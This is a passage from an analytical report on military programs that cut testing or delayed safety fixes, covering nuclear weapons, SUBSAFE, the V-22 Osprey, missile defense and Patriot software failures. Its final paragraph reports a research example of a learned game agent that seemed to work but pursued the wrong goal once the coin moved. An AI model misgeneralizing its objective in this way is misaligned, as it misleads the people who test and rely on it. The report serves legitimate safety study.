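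The panel believed that earlier decisions had put technical and operational requirements ahead of safety. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapon Characteristics Handbook* (1990) is consistent with this view. It rated the stockpile effective and reliable but found that important work remained to make it as safe and secure as technology allowed.

The panel wanted the defense and energy secretaries to commit jointly to safety and to fix the stockpile by retiring some weapons, improving others and designing new ones. The secretaries issued a joint policy statement in 1991. A few years later, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the advocacy group Los Alamos Study Group, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved and attributed much of this to retirements. The end of the arms race therefore brought some of the safety improvements that engineers had wanted while it was under way.

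### What secrecy hid, and from whom

Secrecy delayed these corrections mainly by keeping the evidence from people who could have overruled the responsible officials. Ignorance among the officials themselves was a smaller factor. By mid-1985 Sandia had given its burned-board briefing to about 800 people from outside the laboratory, including several secretaries of the military services, and Cotter had seen the boards himself.

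In 1989 Sandia's staff tried to raise the SRAM-A problem in the annual nuclear safety report to the president and, by Stevens's account, met "a wall of resistance" from military officers on the staffs of the Defense and Energy departments. In the report for 1988, the two departments stated that they had "no significant issues of disagreement" over safety, security and control. A president relying on that report would not have learned that Sandia had been pressing the matter for years.

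The public waited much longer. Jones's 1969 memo on Goldsboro became widely known only in September 2013, when Schlosser gave it to the *Guardian* (KVPR, 2013). Stevens wrote a version of his history for wide circulation among weapon specialists, but the Energy Department limited even that audience by raising the document's classification to secret. Some secrecy was necessary because a detailed account of how a bomb arms would help anyone who stole one, but an official could have told Congress that a missile did not meet the safety standard without explaining its circuits.

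The main problem here was that officials hid a known fault from their own government. Neither the race models, which deal with what rivals hide from each other, nor the Mark 14 torpedo, where secrecy kept crews from understanding their own weapon, would lead one to expect this. Palomares and Thule support this reading. The alert flights stopped after those accidents, which the public could see, while many of the older bombs, whose wiring the public could not see, stayed in service.

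### Critics inside the program

The laboratories partly offset this secrecy because their engineers had access to the secrets but did not work for the armed forces. In 1962 they found that radio waves might trigger a part in one type of bomb, and the government withdrew those bombs until they were fixed. Later, the charring tests led Sandia to stop production of a weapon it had helped design and recall the units already made. Stevens calls it a hallmark of the program that the designers, rather than the users, started such repairs.

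The civilian side also had a vote on the joint groups that reviewed each weapon system. These groups had to publish dissents in their reports, and between 1960 and 1975 the lone civilian member submitted over 90 percent of the roughly 50 minority opinions. One civilian member, Richard Shay, warned that a knowledgeable crewman could tamper with a Polaris submarine's circuits and launch a missile. The military members who had first agreed with him accepted the Navy's partial fix, but Shay did not. Walske eventually heard his case, the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

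Competition between laboratories may have helped too. When the laboratory directors testified in 1990, Livermore's director expressed the strongest concern about the SRAM-A, whose warhead was designed by rival Los Alamos. The laboratories may also have stood to earn money by replacing unsafe weapons, although Sandia's vice presidents had opposed the refits partly to protect spending on new research.

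These critics had limited power. Sandia could warn, dissent and brief visitors, but it could not take a missile off a bomber. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, pointed out in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that Sandia assigned many more people to reliability than to safety. His managers recalled the paper and kept a single copy on file, though the debate he started helped bring about the new safety department.

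### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The Navy had no true doctrine for submarine safety at the time, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the design and construction of its ships. The Navy reviewed its designs and specifications and set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, before the end of the year.

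SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the systems that bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Builders must show that the material, workmanship and testing of these parts meet the requirements, and the Navy must maintain the certification throughout the submarine's life. A U.S. Navy presentation describes two kinds of audit. One examines a particular submarine and is critical to its certification for sea trials and unrestricted operations. The other checks whether the policies and everyday practices of a shipyard or other facility follow the rules.

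The program also divides authority among three parties. A program manager runs the project and watches cost and schedule, an independent technical authority sets the requirements, and an independent safety and quality authority checks that the work meets them. A manager who is running late therefore can't relax a standard alone. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was in charge of ship design, told Congress in 2003 that he was the technical authority (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, lists the great pressure of cost and schedule as one reason for so much checking, and adds that an honest mistake can be as deadly as malpractice.

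This is a stronger position than DOT&E's, because a submarine without SUBSAFE certification cannot begin unrestricted operations.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. The Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the program's first 50 years, according to Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired its oversight committee. The size of the difference suggests that SUBSAFE helped, but better designs and training must also have contributed, and many of the earlier losses involved much more primitive boats.

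Even this reform took years, and the operational demands of the Cold War could delay safety work. The Navy did not issue its manual of certification requirements until 1974. In 1968 it lost the *Scorpion* with 99 men aboard. The submarine was not certified, because the Navy had postponed part of its safety work to shorten an overhaul and return it to service. Investigators still disagree about why it sank, so the postponement may not have been to blame.

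### Why the Navy moved faster

The sinking of the *Thresher* killed 129 people at once and was public knowledge. The older bombs never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so they looked safe by a simple count of disasters. Their critics had to argue from burned circuit boards and near misses, most of them secret.

Making a submarine safer also made it a better weapon, since a boat that can dive deep and come back is better at fighting. Safer warheads, however, often reduced military capability. Insensitive explosive is less powerful for its weight, so warheads that use it are heavier, and a missile carrying them has a shorter range or holds fewer of them.

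Power was also divided differently. The Navy ran both the submarines and the safety program, and it gave its inspectors the right to withhold certification. For nuclear weapons, the laboratories had the knowledge, but the armed forces controlled the weapons on alert and would have borne much of the cost of repairs. The work also differed in scale, with perhaps a hundred submarines to certify and many thousands of weapons to refit.

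Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But while SUBSAFE was in force, the Navy accepted the more sensitive explosive in a new warhead for its Trident II missile, largely to save weight. The Drell panel singled out this choice for concern, partly because the warheads sat close around a rocket motor whose propellant could itself detonate. The same organization, facing the same Soviet Union, was careful about submarines and accepted this risk, so neither a cautious culture nor the strength of the rivalry can explain the difference. The submarine fault had drowned the Navy's own sailors and made its submarines worse at fighting, whereas the warhead fault had killed nobody and fixing it would have reduced the missile's range.

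## The V-22 Osprey and national missile defense

The Navy made submarines safer partly because its own sailors were in danger. The V-22 Osprey carries up to 24 Marines. It is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two large rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The program's managers cut tests despite the similar danger to the Marines, and even though Bell and Boeing, which built the aircraft together, had no close rival.

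### How a tiltrotor loses lift

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks fast with little forward speed, it drops into that moving air, which curls up around the blade tips and passes through the rotor again. The rotor then loses much of its lift, a condition called vortex ring state. An ordinary helicopter in this state sinks faster and may land hard, but it usually stays upright.

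The Osprey has a rotor at each wingtip, and one can lose lift while the other keeps it. According to a DOT&E report quoted in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the aircraft then rolls sharply toward the side that lost lift, drops its nose and dives. Near the ground, the pilots may have no chance to recover.

The program had planned to test the flight controls in 103 combinations of speed, weight and rate of descent. Flight testing began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To save time and money, managers cut the 103 combinations to 49, and pilots flew only 33. The 16 they did not fly were for a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. Scharre describes all 103 as tests of vortex ring state, but GAO describes a broader set that included those tests.

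On April 8, 2000, an Osprey taking part in operational testing came in to land at night at Marana, Arizona. It was flying slowly and descending at more than twice the flight manual's warning threshold of 800 feet per minute. One rotor lost lift, the aircraft rolled over, and all 19 Marines aboard died.

The pilots had exceeded a limit, but the manual barely explained why the limit mattered. The Navy's operational testers blamed the manual's weak warning on incomplete developmental testing and found that the flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. DOT&E wrote that people had known vortex ring state was possible in the Osprey but had not expected such a violent roll.

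Nobody can be sure the skipped tests would have saved the 19 Marines, though some would have covered conditions close to those of the crash. After the accident, Navy pilots explored the problem thoroughly and learned where the danger began and that tilting the rotors forward could restore control. The Osprey also got a cockpit warning for descending too fast.

### A funding deadline

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes the program manager's remark, published in *Wired* in 2005, that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. He was speaking in retrospect, but the documents GAO reviewed in 2000 also listed cost and schedule as the reasons for the cuts.

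Such a deadline can be powerful because Congress provides money a year at a time and programs compete for it. GAO found that a failed test could make any weapons program look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts. Managers therefore had reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about the results.

The Osprey's managers also obtained waivers for its operational tests. They requested 21, including 11 for serious deficiencies that developmental testing had found. Testers could not fly the aircraft in icing conditions or in air combat maneuvers. Officials relaxed some requirements, raising the distance allowed for a short takeoff on land from 500 feet to 3,000. In August 2000, Department of Defense auditors warned that 22 deficiencies would still be uncorrected when officials decided on full-rate production that December.

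On December 11, another Osprey crashed after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four more Marines. Defense Secretary William Cohen postponed full-rate production until a panel of outside experts had reviewed the program.

The panel recommended restructuring the program, continuing it, and gradually returning the aircraft to flight. Its chairman, the retired general J.R. Dailey, said on PBS that "this airplane can do the job and can be made to work." The Marines badly wanted to replace their aging helicopters. Congress also liked the prospect of versions for several services, civilian aircraft and exports, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Critics argued that tiltrotors were too risky and too expensive for what they offered.

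The Osprey did not fly again until May 2002. After further tests, DOT&E judged it effective and suitable in September 2005, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that month (DOT&E, *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*, 2005). The program had omitted 103 test conditions to stay on schedule, but after 23 Marines died, it accepted a delay of almost five years.

### The later crashes

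The Osprey's record improved for a while. In the decade before a fatal crash in Morocco in 2012, its accident rate was about half the Marine Corps average, according to Braganca, who defended the aircraft in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. But four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counts 65 deaths in all, 30 of them before the aircraft entered service in 2007.

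The Osprey's recent safety record differs by version. From fiscal 2015 to 2024, the Marine version had 2.56 of the most severe accidents per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67 for all aircraft. The Air Force version, which flies special operations missions, had 11.55, against an Air Force average of 1.65. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that when somewhat less severe accidents are included, both services' Osprey accident rates were 36 to 88 percent higher in fiscal 2023 and 2024 than each service's average for the previous eight years.

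More testing before production might have prevented at least one of the later crashes. After the Marana accident, investigators noted that developmental pilots had spent only 11.7 hours flying Ospreys in formation, and DOT&E asked for more tests of how one aircraft's airflow affects another. In June 2012 an Air Force Osprey in Florida flew into the wake of the aircraft ahead, rolled and crashed, injuring all five crew members. Investigators found that the Air Force's model of the wake was not good enough for pilots to judge a safe distance.

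In another case, testers had found the danger but the program had not removed it. They reported in 2000 that the rotors blew sand into the aircraft. In May 2015 an Osprey in Hawaii took in dust while trying to land and lost engine power, and two Marines died. A similar loss of power when landing in poor visibility was still on the Navy's list of unresolved risks in 2025, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

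The two most recent mechanical crashes are harder to blame on inadequate testing before production. In June 2022 a clutch problem brought down an Osprey in California, killing five Marines. The clutch between engine and rotor can slip and then suddenly re-engage, sending a surge of power through the gears. These events have occurred in parts with more than 800 flight hours, and both of the relevant parts on the crashed aircraft had more than 2,000. Probably only a very long endurance test would have revealed the problem in advance. But the program first saw it in 2010, and the Navy's review found that there was no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023.

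In November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, killing eight people. Impurities in the steel had probably weakened a gear. Investigators also faulted the pilot for not landing sooner after repeated warnings. The program had evidence of the flaw, which testers can easily miss because it affects only some gears. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* reports 22 cases of cracked gears since 2006. The program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, according to Newsday.

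The program also failed more widely to act on known faults. The Navy's review, published in December 2025, covered 12 of the most severe accidents over four years. In five of them, risks that the program had identified but not adequately reduced led to catastrophic outcomes, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also recommended changes, but nobody had set up a way to check that they were made. The Navy blamed slow repairs on technical difficulty, competing priorities for money and a lack of urgency.

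The Navy still considers the Osprey airworthy under its current restrictions, according to the announcement that NAVAIR (2025), the command responsible for naval aircraft, released with the review. Dougherty and Walsh (2026), in *V-22 Program Update*, told Congress that the services had completed 24 of the review's 32 recommendations and begun installing gearboxes made from cleaner steel. They also reported more than 127,000 flight hours without a clutch incident since the program limited how long the part can stay in service. But the gearbox repairs won't be complete until 2034. An internal assessment obtained by The Air Current estimated that the new steel would cut the risk from impurities by 85 percent, leaving it still above one catastrophic failure per million flight hours.

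### Interceptors by 2004

The Osprey's managers hurried because they feared losing money, but the pressure to hurry national missile defense came from a president's deadline and fear of a foreign enemy. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles, chiefly from North Korea. Radars track an incoming warhead, and a rocket launched from Alaska or California carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with its own sensors and steers into its path. The two meet at several miles per second, so the impact alone destroys the warhead, but a tiny steering error means a miss. The kill vehicle also has to tell the warhead from any decoys, which is hard because a light balloon travels through space just as fast.

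On December 17, 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to put the first interceptors into service by 2004. Six days earlier, an intercept test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

The Pentagon had already freed the program from many of its usual rules. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from the normal process for setting requirements. The agency would field what it had and improve it later. Standard purchasing rules would apply only when one of the services took over a system. The agency also bought the interceptors with research money, as part of a test site that could be used in an emergency. The program therefore did not need a full-rate production decision, and the law requires operational tests to be completed only before that decision. In early 2003 the administration asked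 Congress for an explicit exemption from operational testing, but Congress did not agree.

When workers lowered the first interceptor into a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004, the system had hit its target in five of eight attempts. All eight used a slower substitute rocket and a prototype kill vehicle, and the target carried a beacon that helped the system track it. The Missile Defense Agency had not attempted an intercept since a failed test in December 2002, and had never attempted one with the design now in the silo. In April 2004, GAO had warned that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert.

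The next two tests failed before the interceptor left the ground. In December 2004 a software check shut down the launch, and in February 2005 a support arm in the silo did not move out of the way. Both faults were minor, but either could have stopped a launch in a real attack. After an outside review, the agency slowed its flight tests and did more work on the ground. In September 2006, more than two years after the first interceptor went into its silo, the fielded design hit a target for the first time.

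| Period | Intercept attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

That makes 12 hits in 20 attempts through 2023, counting a two-interceptor test in 2019 as one attempt and leaving out a test in which the target failed. The 60 percent rate is a poor estimate of how well the system works now, because the agency has changed the hardware and the tests have become harder. The last four hits are encouraging, and one was the first against an intercontinental-range target. But four tests in almost ten years are very few, and the people running them knew roughly when the target was coming.

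### Is a partly tested shield better than none?

Defenders of the 2002 decision argued that the country had no other defense against a long-range missile, and that if an attack came before testing was complete, even an interceptor with a 30 percent chance of working might save a city. North Korea had surprised American intelligence in 1998 by launching a three-stage rocket over Japan. Rumsfeld also thought the military would learn by operating the system.

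Testers replied that faults cost more to fix once a weapon is in the field. This happened with a newer kill vehicle, which the agency began fielding in 2008, before trying it in an intercept test. The vehicle failed its first two attempts, both in 2010, and did not hit a target until 2014. By 2012, GAO put the cost of proving this version in flight at about $1 billion, up from an original estimate of $236 million.

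Philip Coyle, a former director of DOT&E, was among the critics who warned that a partly tested shield could also give leaders false confidence. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting and failures are independent, firing four at one warhead gives a 97 percent chance of at least one hit. But interceptors built to the same design can share a fault that may make all four miss. A president who believed the 97 percent figure might take unjustified risks in a crisis.

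The argument for fielding early was reasonable given what officials knew in 2002, but it looks weaker in hindsight. North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until July 2017. Waiting for the fielded design to hit a target would have delayed the system by about two years. Officials could not have known how much time they had, but this uncertainty doesn't explain why they fielded another untested kill vehicle in 2008.

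Fear of an enemy can be a reason to test a weapon, but it helped persuade the Pentagon to field national missile defense without knowing whether it worked. A missile shield can seem useful without stopping a missile, because it may reassure the public or make an enemy hesitate. In peacetime, only a test can show that the shield doesn't work, so testing may reveal little that its owner would want an enemy to know.

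The Pentagon later became more careful about the same system. In August 2019 it canceled a redesigned kill vehicle because of design problems, after spending about $1.2 billion on it. North Korea was by then a more serious threat than in 2002, so a simple race-to-the-bottom theory would predict less caution. But the military already had more than 40 interceptors in silos, and canceling a replacement is easier than leaving silos empty.

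### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger missile shield, later named Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ended, which gave the Pentagon less than four years. The plan combines existing defenses with interceptors in orbit, which no country has deployed.

The deadline is much like the one Bush set in 2002. CNN reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon planned a major test of Golden Dome shortly before the November 2028 election, which would leave little time to fix any faults before the president's deadline. CNN had also reported, from unnamed sources, that Hegseth cut DOT&E after officials objected to the office's plans to oversee the program's testing. Hegseth's order gave efficiency as the reason, and anonymous accounts of motive are weak evidence. Still, the cuts left fewer independent testers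 for a program that will need many.

In 2002, missile defense needed a special exemption from the Pentagon's requirements process. Now that the Pentagon has abolished JCIDS, the later version of that process, other programs have some of the same freedom.

Golden Dome would repeat the 2002 approach if the Pentagon bought orbital interceptors in large numbers, or counted on them in its war plans, before one had hit a realistic target. Setting an ambitious date does not by itself repeat that approach. The program includes Patriot and other defenses with long test records, and managers can build a few orbital interceptors for experiments without relying on them.

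### Deadlines instead of rivals

Both programs advanced faster than their testing, although neither had to beat a competitor to market. A program office competes with other weapons programs inside its own government and may lose its budget to one of them if it misses a milestone. A president's deadline creates a different pressure, because officials who miss it embarrass the president, even if nobody else wants the money.

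The Osprey program skipped 70 of 103 planned test conditions, or 68 percent, and the commercial record has no comparable figure. This shows that a weapons program can make deep cuts to testing, but the figure covers one group of tests in a program famous for its crashes, so it is weak evidence about the average program. Other programs also delayed or cut testing. The F-35 went into production before its first flight, and in 2001 GAO described late or incomplete testing as a widespread problem at the Pentagon.

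The two cases also call for different remedies. The Osprey's managers needed to know that they would not lose their funding if testing took longer. For missile defense, an agreement with North Korea might have reduced the pressure, but the president would still have been free to set a deployment date. A rule requiring one successful intercept with the actual design before deployment would have applied whether the pressure came from North Korea or from the president.

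## The Patriot missile system's software failures

The Patriot, the US Army's main air defense system, also shoots down missiles, though at much shorter range than the interceptors in Alaska. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and its crew may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. Unlike modern AI, it follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, but it is the closest forerunner with a detailed public record. In 1991, a Patriot failed to stop a missile that killed 28 Americans, and in 2003, Patriots killed three airmen on their own side. Both times, people in the Army already knew about an important fault.

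### A clock that lost time

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes signals only from a small area around that point, called the "range gate." If it detects an object there, it treats the object as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile and can't fire at it.

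The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless string of digits, as one-third is in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too low by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, and a Scud covers more than half a kilometer in that time. GAO gives these figures:

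| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the gate. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

By itself, the slow clock should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow by the same proportion, the error in the difference is tiny. But Skeel found that programmers had changed the software during the Gulf deployment to cope with fast missiles. They added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but missed some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a reading with the old error from one without it, so the errors no longer canceled and the flaw became dangerous.

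### Why the patch came a day late

The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and ran for days. American commanders did not use data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on February 11 the Patriot program office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

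The office released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. Officials told GAO that the delay was due to the time it took to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

Crews could have kept the battery safe without the patch by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The office could have worked out how often they needed to do this. The system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent in eight hours, and at that rate the shift would reach 50 percent in 20 hours. But nobody at the office did this calculation. On February 21 the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

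The Army wrote a patch quickly, within five days of receiving data on the fault, so it did not ignore the problem. But its warning didn't tell crews how many hours they could safely run the system before restarting it, and they needed that number more than new software. It's also uncertain whether a working clock would have saved the soldiers, since critics seriously doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds.

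### Two friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots probably stopped them all. But two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war destroyed friendly aircraft.

That is 18 percent of the engagements, but coalition planes flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down only about one plane per 20,000 sorties. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a rare error could account for a large share of the shots. Any automated weapon that looks for a few enemies among many friends or civilians has this problem.

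Late on March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, rather than the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado should have answered the battery's coded radio signal through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), but its encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode, perhaps because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

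The crew had about a minute to decide and was watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. They fired, killing both men aboard. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Shortly afterward, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the plane. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check a target again before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that on April 2 radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but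 found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### What the inquiries found

US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules as a contributing factor, along with the software's criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications and the Tornado's faulty IFF.

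*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's public summary on the F/A-18 did not explain why two batteries had reported an incoming missile. The summary took more than 20 months to appear because the head of the command had asked for a review of the findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the 1970s, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

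The Defense Science Board identified three broader weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, Patriot batteries could not see what other radars detected, and the Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly planes. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to distrust the machine. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The Army's own board was more critical, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes its view that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard." Training problems have persisted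 since the Patriot's early software. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that after the Navy shot down one of its own jets, a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Warnings before 2003

The IFF weakness had shown up in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Operational tests had also shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army neither fully corrected this in later software nor taught crews about it. He had warned about relying on automation in air defense in an unpublished 1992 paper, but after the Gulf War the Army cut the training and experience of Patriot crews.

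In an interview for Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, Hawley described an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. His user tests had found it prone to error, but he said the Army fielded it anyway because so much money had already been spent on it. His account is good evidence that the Army once fielded a design its testers had criticized, but no inquiry linked that interface to the 2003 shootdowns.

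None of these accounts describes the Army as hurrying to match a rival's air defenses. Hawley blames complacency after the Patriot's apparent success in 1991. The Cold War did have an indirect effect, because engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defense system. Firing at the wrong object would have been a small worry in a nuclear attack, but the Army kept the mode for a setting where that mistake mattered much more.

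The Army corrected the 1991 clock fault, which let enemy missiles through, within days. It left the identification problem, which mainly endangered other services' and allies' aircraft, unfixed for years. The identification problem was also harder to fix, so the difference in speed may not reflect the Army's priorities alone. But after the second shootdown, the Air Force, whose planes were also at risk, took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, and Patriots did not fire again in that campaign. As with SUBSAFE, caution came quickly once an organization that stood to lose from an accident had the power to refuse permission.

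Repairs went more slowly. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the faults, crews still often shot down friendly aircraft or nearly did, and the request to release the software mostly left this out, according to Hawley. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system. But ten years after that report, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests.

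### Accidents that begin with a contract

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks accidents like these begin with how armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and contractors design, build, test and deliver the system in sequence. Users first try the system when it's nearly finished. Ding describes three ways this can cause accidents. Designers who rarely meet users build confusing controls. They also overlook dangers that users would have anticipated, such as a Patriot battery running for days. And by the time users report a problem, changing the design is too slow or expensive.

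Ding contrasts this with two older theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which trouble spreads quickly. High-reliability theory holds that some organizations, such as the Navy's submarine force with its SUBSAFE program, can run dangerous technology safely for long periods. Ding objects that people who apply these theories to military software focus on what happens after it reaches its users.

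| Theory | Where accidents begin | Patriot evidence that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Unexpected interactions in a complex, fast system | The false missile track before the F/A-18 shootdown |
| High reliability | Poor training and habits among those who run the system | Rote drills and unquestioning trust in the software |
| Software development | Buyers and contractors who hear from users too late | Identification faults known from tests and exercises |

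Ding says the Dhahran failure was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix, but they understood it only after the Israeli data arrived. Before that, a partial software change had interacted with an old rounding error in a way its programmers had missed, which is close to what Perrow describes. Hawley, Ding's main source on the Patriot, blames the waterfall model but also calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents and says Patriot units fell short of high reliability. The theories therefore describe different stages of a failure more than they compete, and Ding accepts that bad purchasing can produce the complexity and poor training that the other two theories emphasize.

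His other cases involve controls and displays. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew reported that the climbing plane was descending. An engineer with combat experience had asked in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but managers refused, partly for sound technical reasons. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering system had confused the crew about which station controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on control design, and sailors elsewhere in the fleet had been switching the touch screens off. But the *McCain*'s crew was also exhausted and poorly trained.

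Ding's only success story is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works in short cycles with constant user feedback, had built the tool used to plan the flights. When the airlift overloaded it, the team made repairs within 12 hours. Liaison officers told the team what planners needed. The military flew out more than 120,000 people.

These cases make the theory plausible, but they can't show how much the waterfall model adds to risk. It was the usual way to build military software, so it was also used for many systems that never had a serious accident. Kabul was a single 17-day operation, and a failure there might have left a plane without a tanker to refuel it, whereas a Patriot error can kill a crew in seconds. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command systems.

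### Can faster development be safer?

If Ding is right, faster, commercial-style development could make weapons safer. He argues that established contractors have little reason to give up the waterfall model, because doing so might lose them work to more flexible competitors. On this view, too little competition among suppliers helps a dangerous practice persist, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

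The Patriot's history supports part of this argument. Years of slow development did not fix the IFF problem, while feedback from Israeli users led to a patch for the clock error in five days. But the software also changed six times during the Gulf War, and one of the changes made for that deployment made the clock error matter. Running the new software for a full day might have revealed the fault, but the Army did not carry out an endurance test until after the war. Fast development is safer when each update is tested this way, including the functions that nobody meant to change.

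User feedback helps only if someone has to act on it. Testers, pilots and Hawley had all raised concerns about the Patriot before 2003. Better training and narrower criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles might not have required a new design, so the waterfall model explains only part of the delay. Users can also miss dangers in a system they don't yet understand. Hawley warns against relying on questionnaires because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know."

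### Faults that users cannot see

Machine learning makes this harder. Engineers could trace the Dhahran failure to one multiplication, but a neural network learns its behavior from data, so there is no written rule to inspect. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS paper on AI in national security, describes a program that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game. The program appeared to work perfectly until researchers moved the coin, and then it ignored the coin and kept going right.

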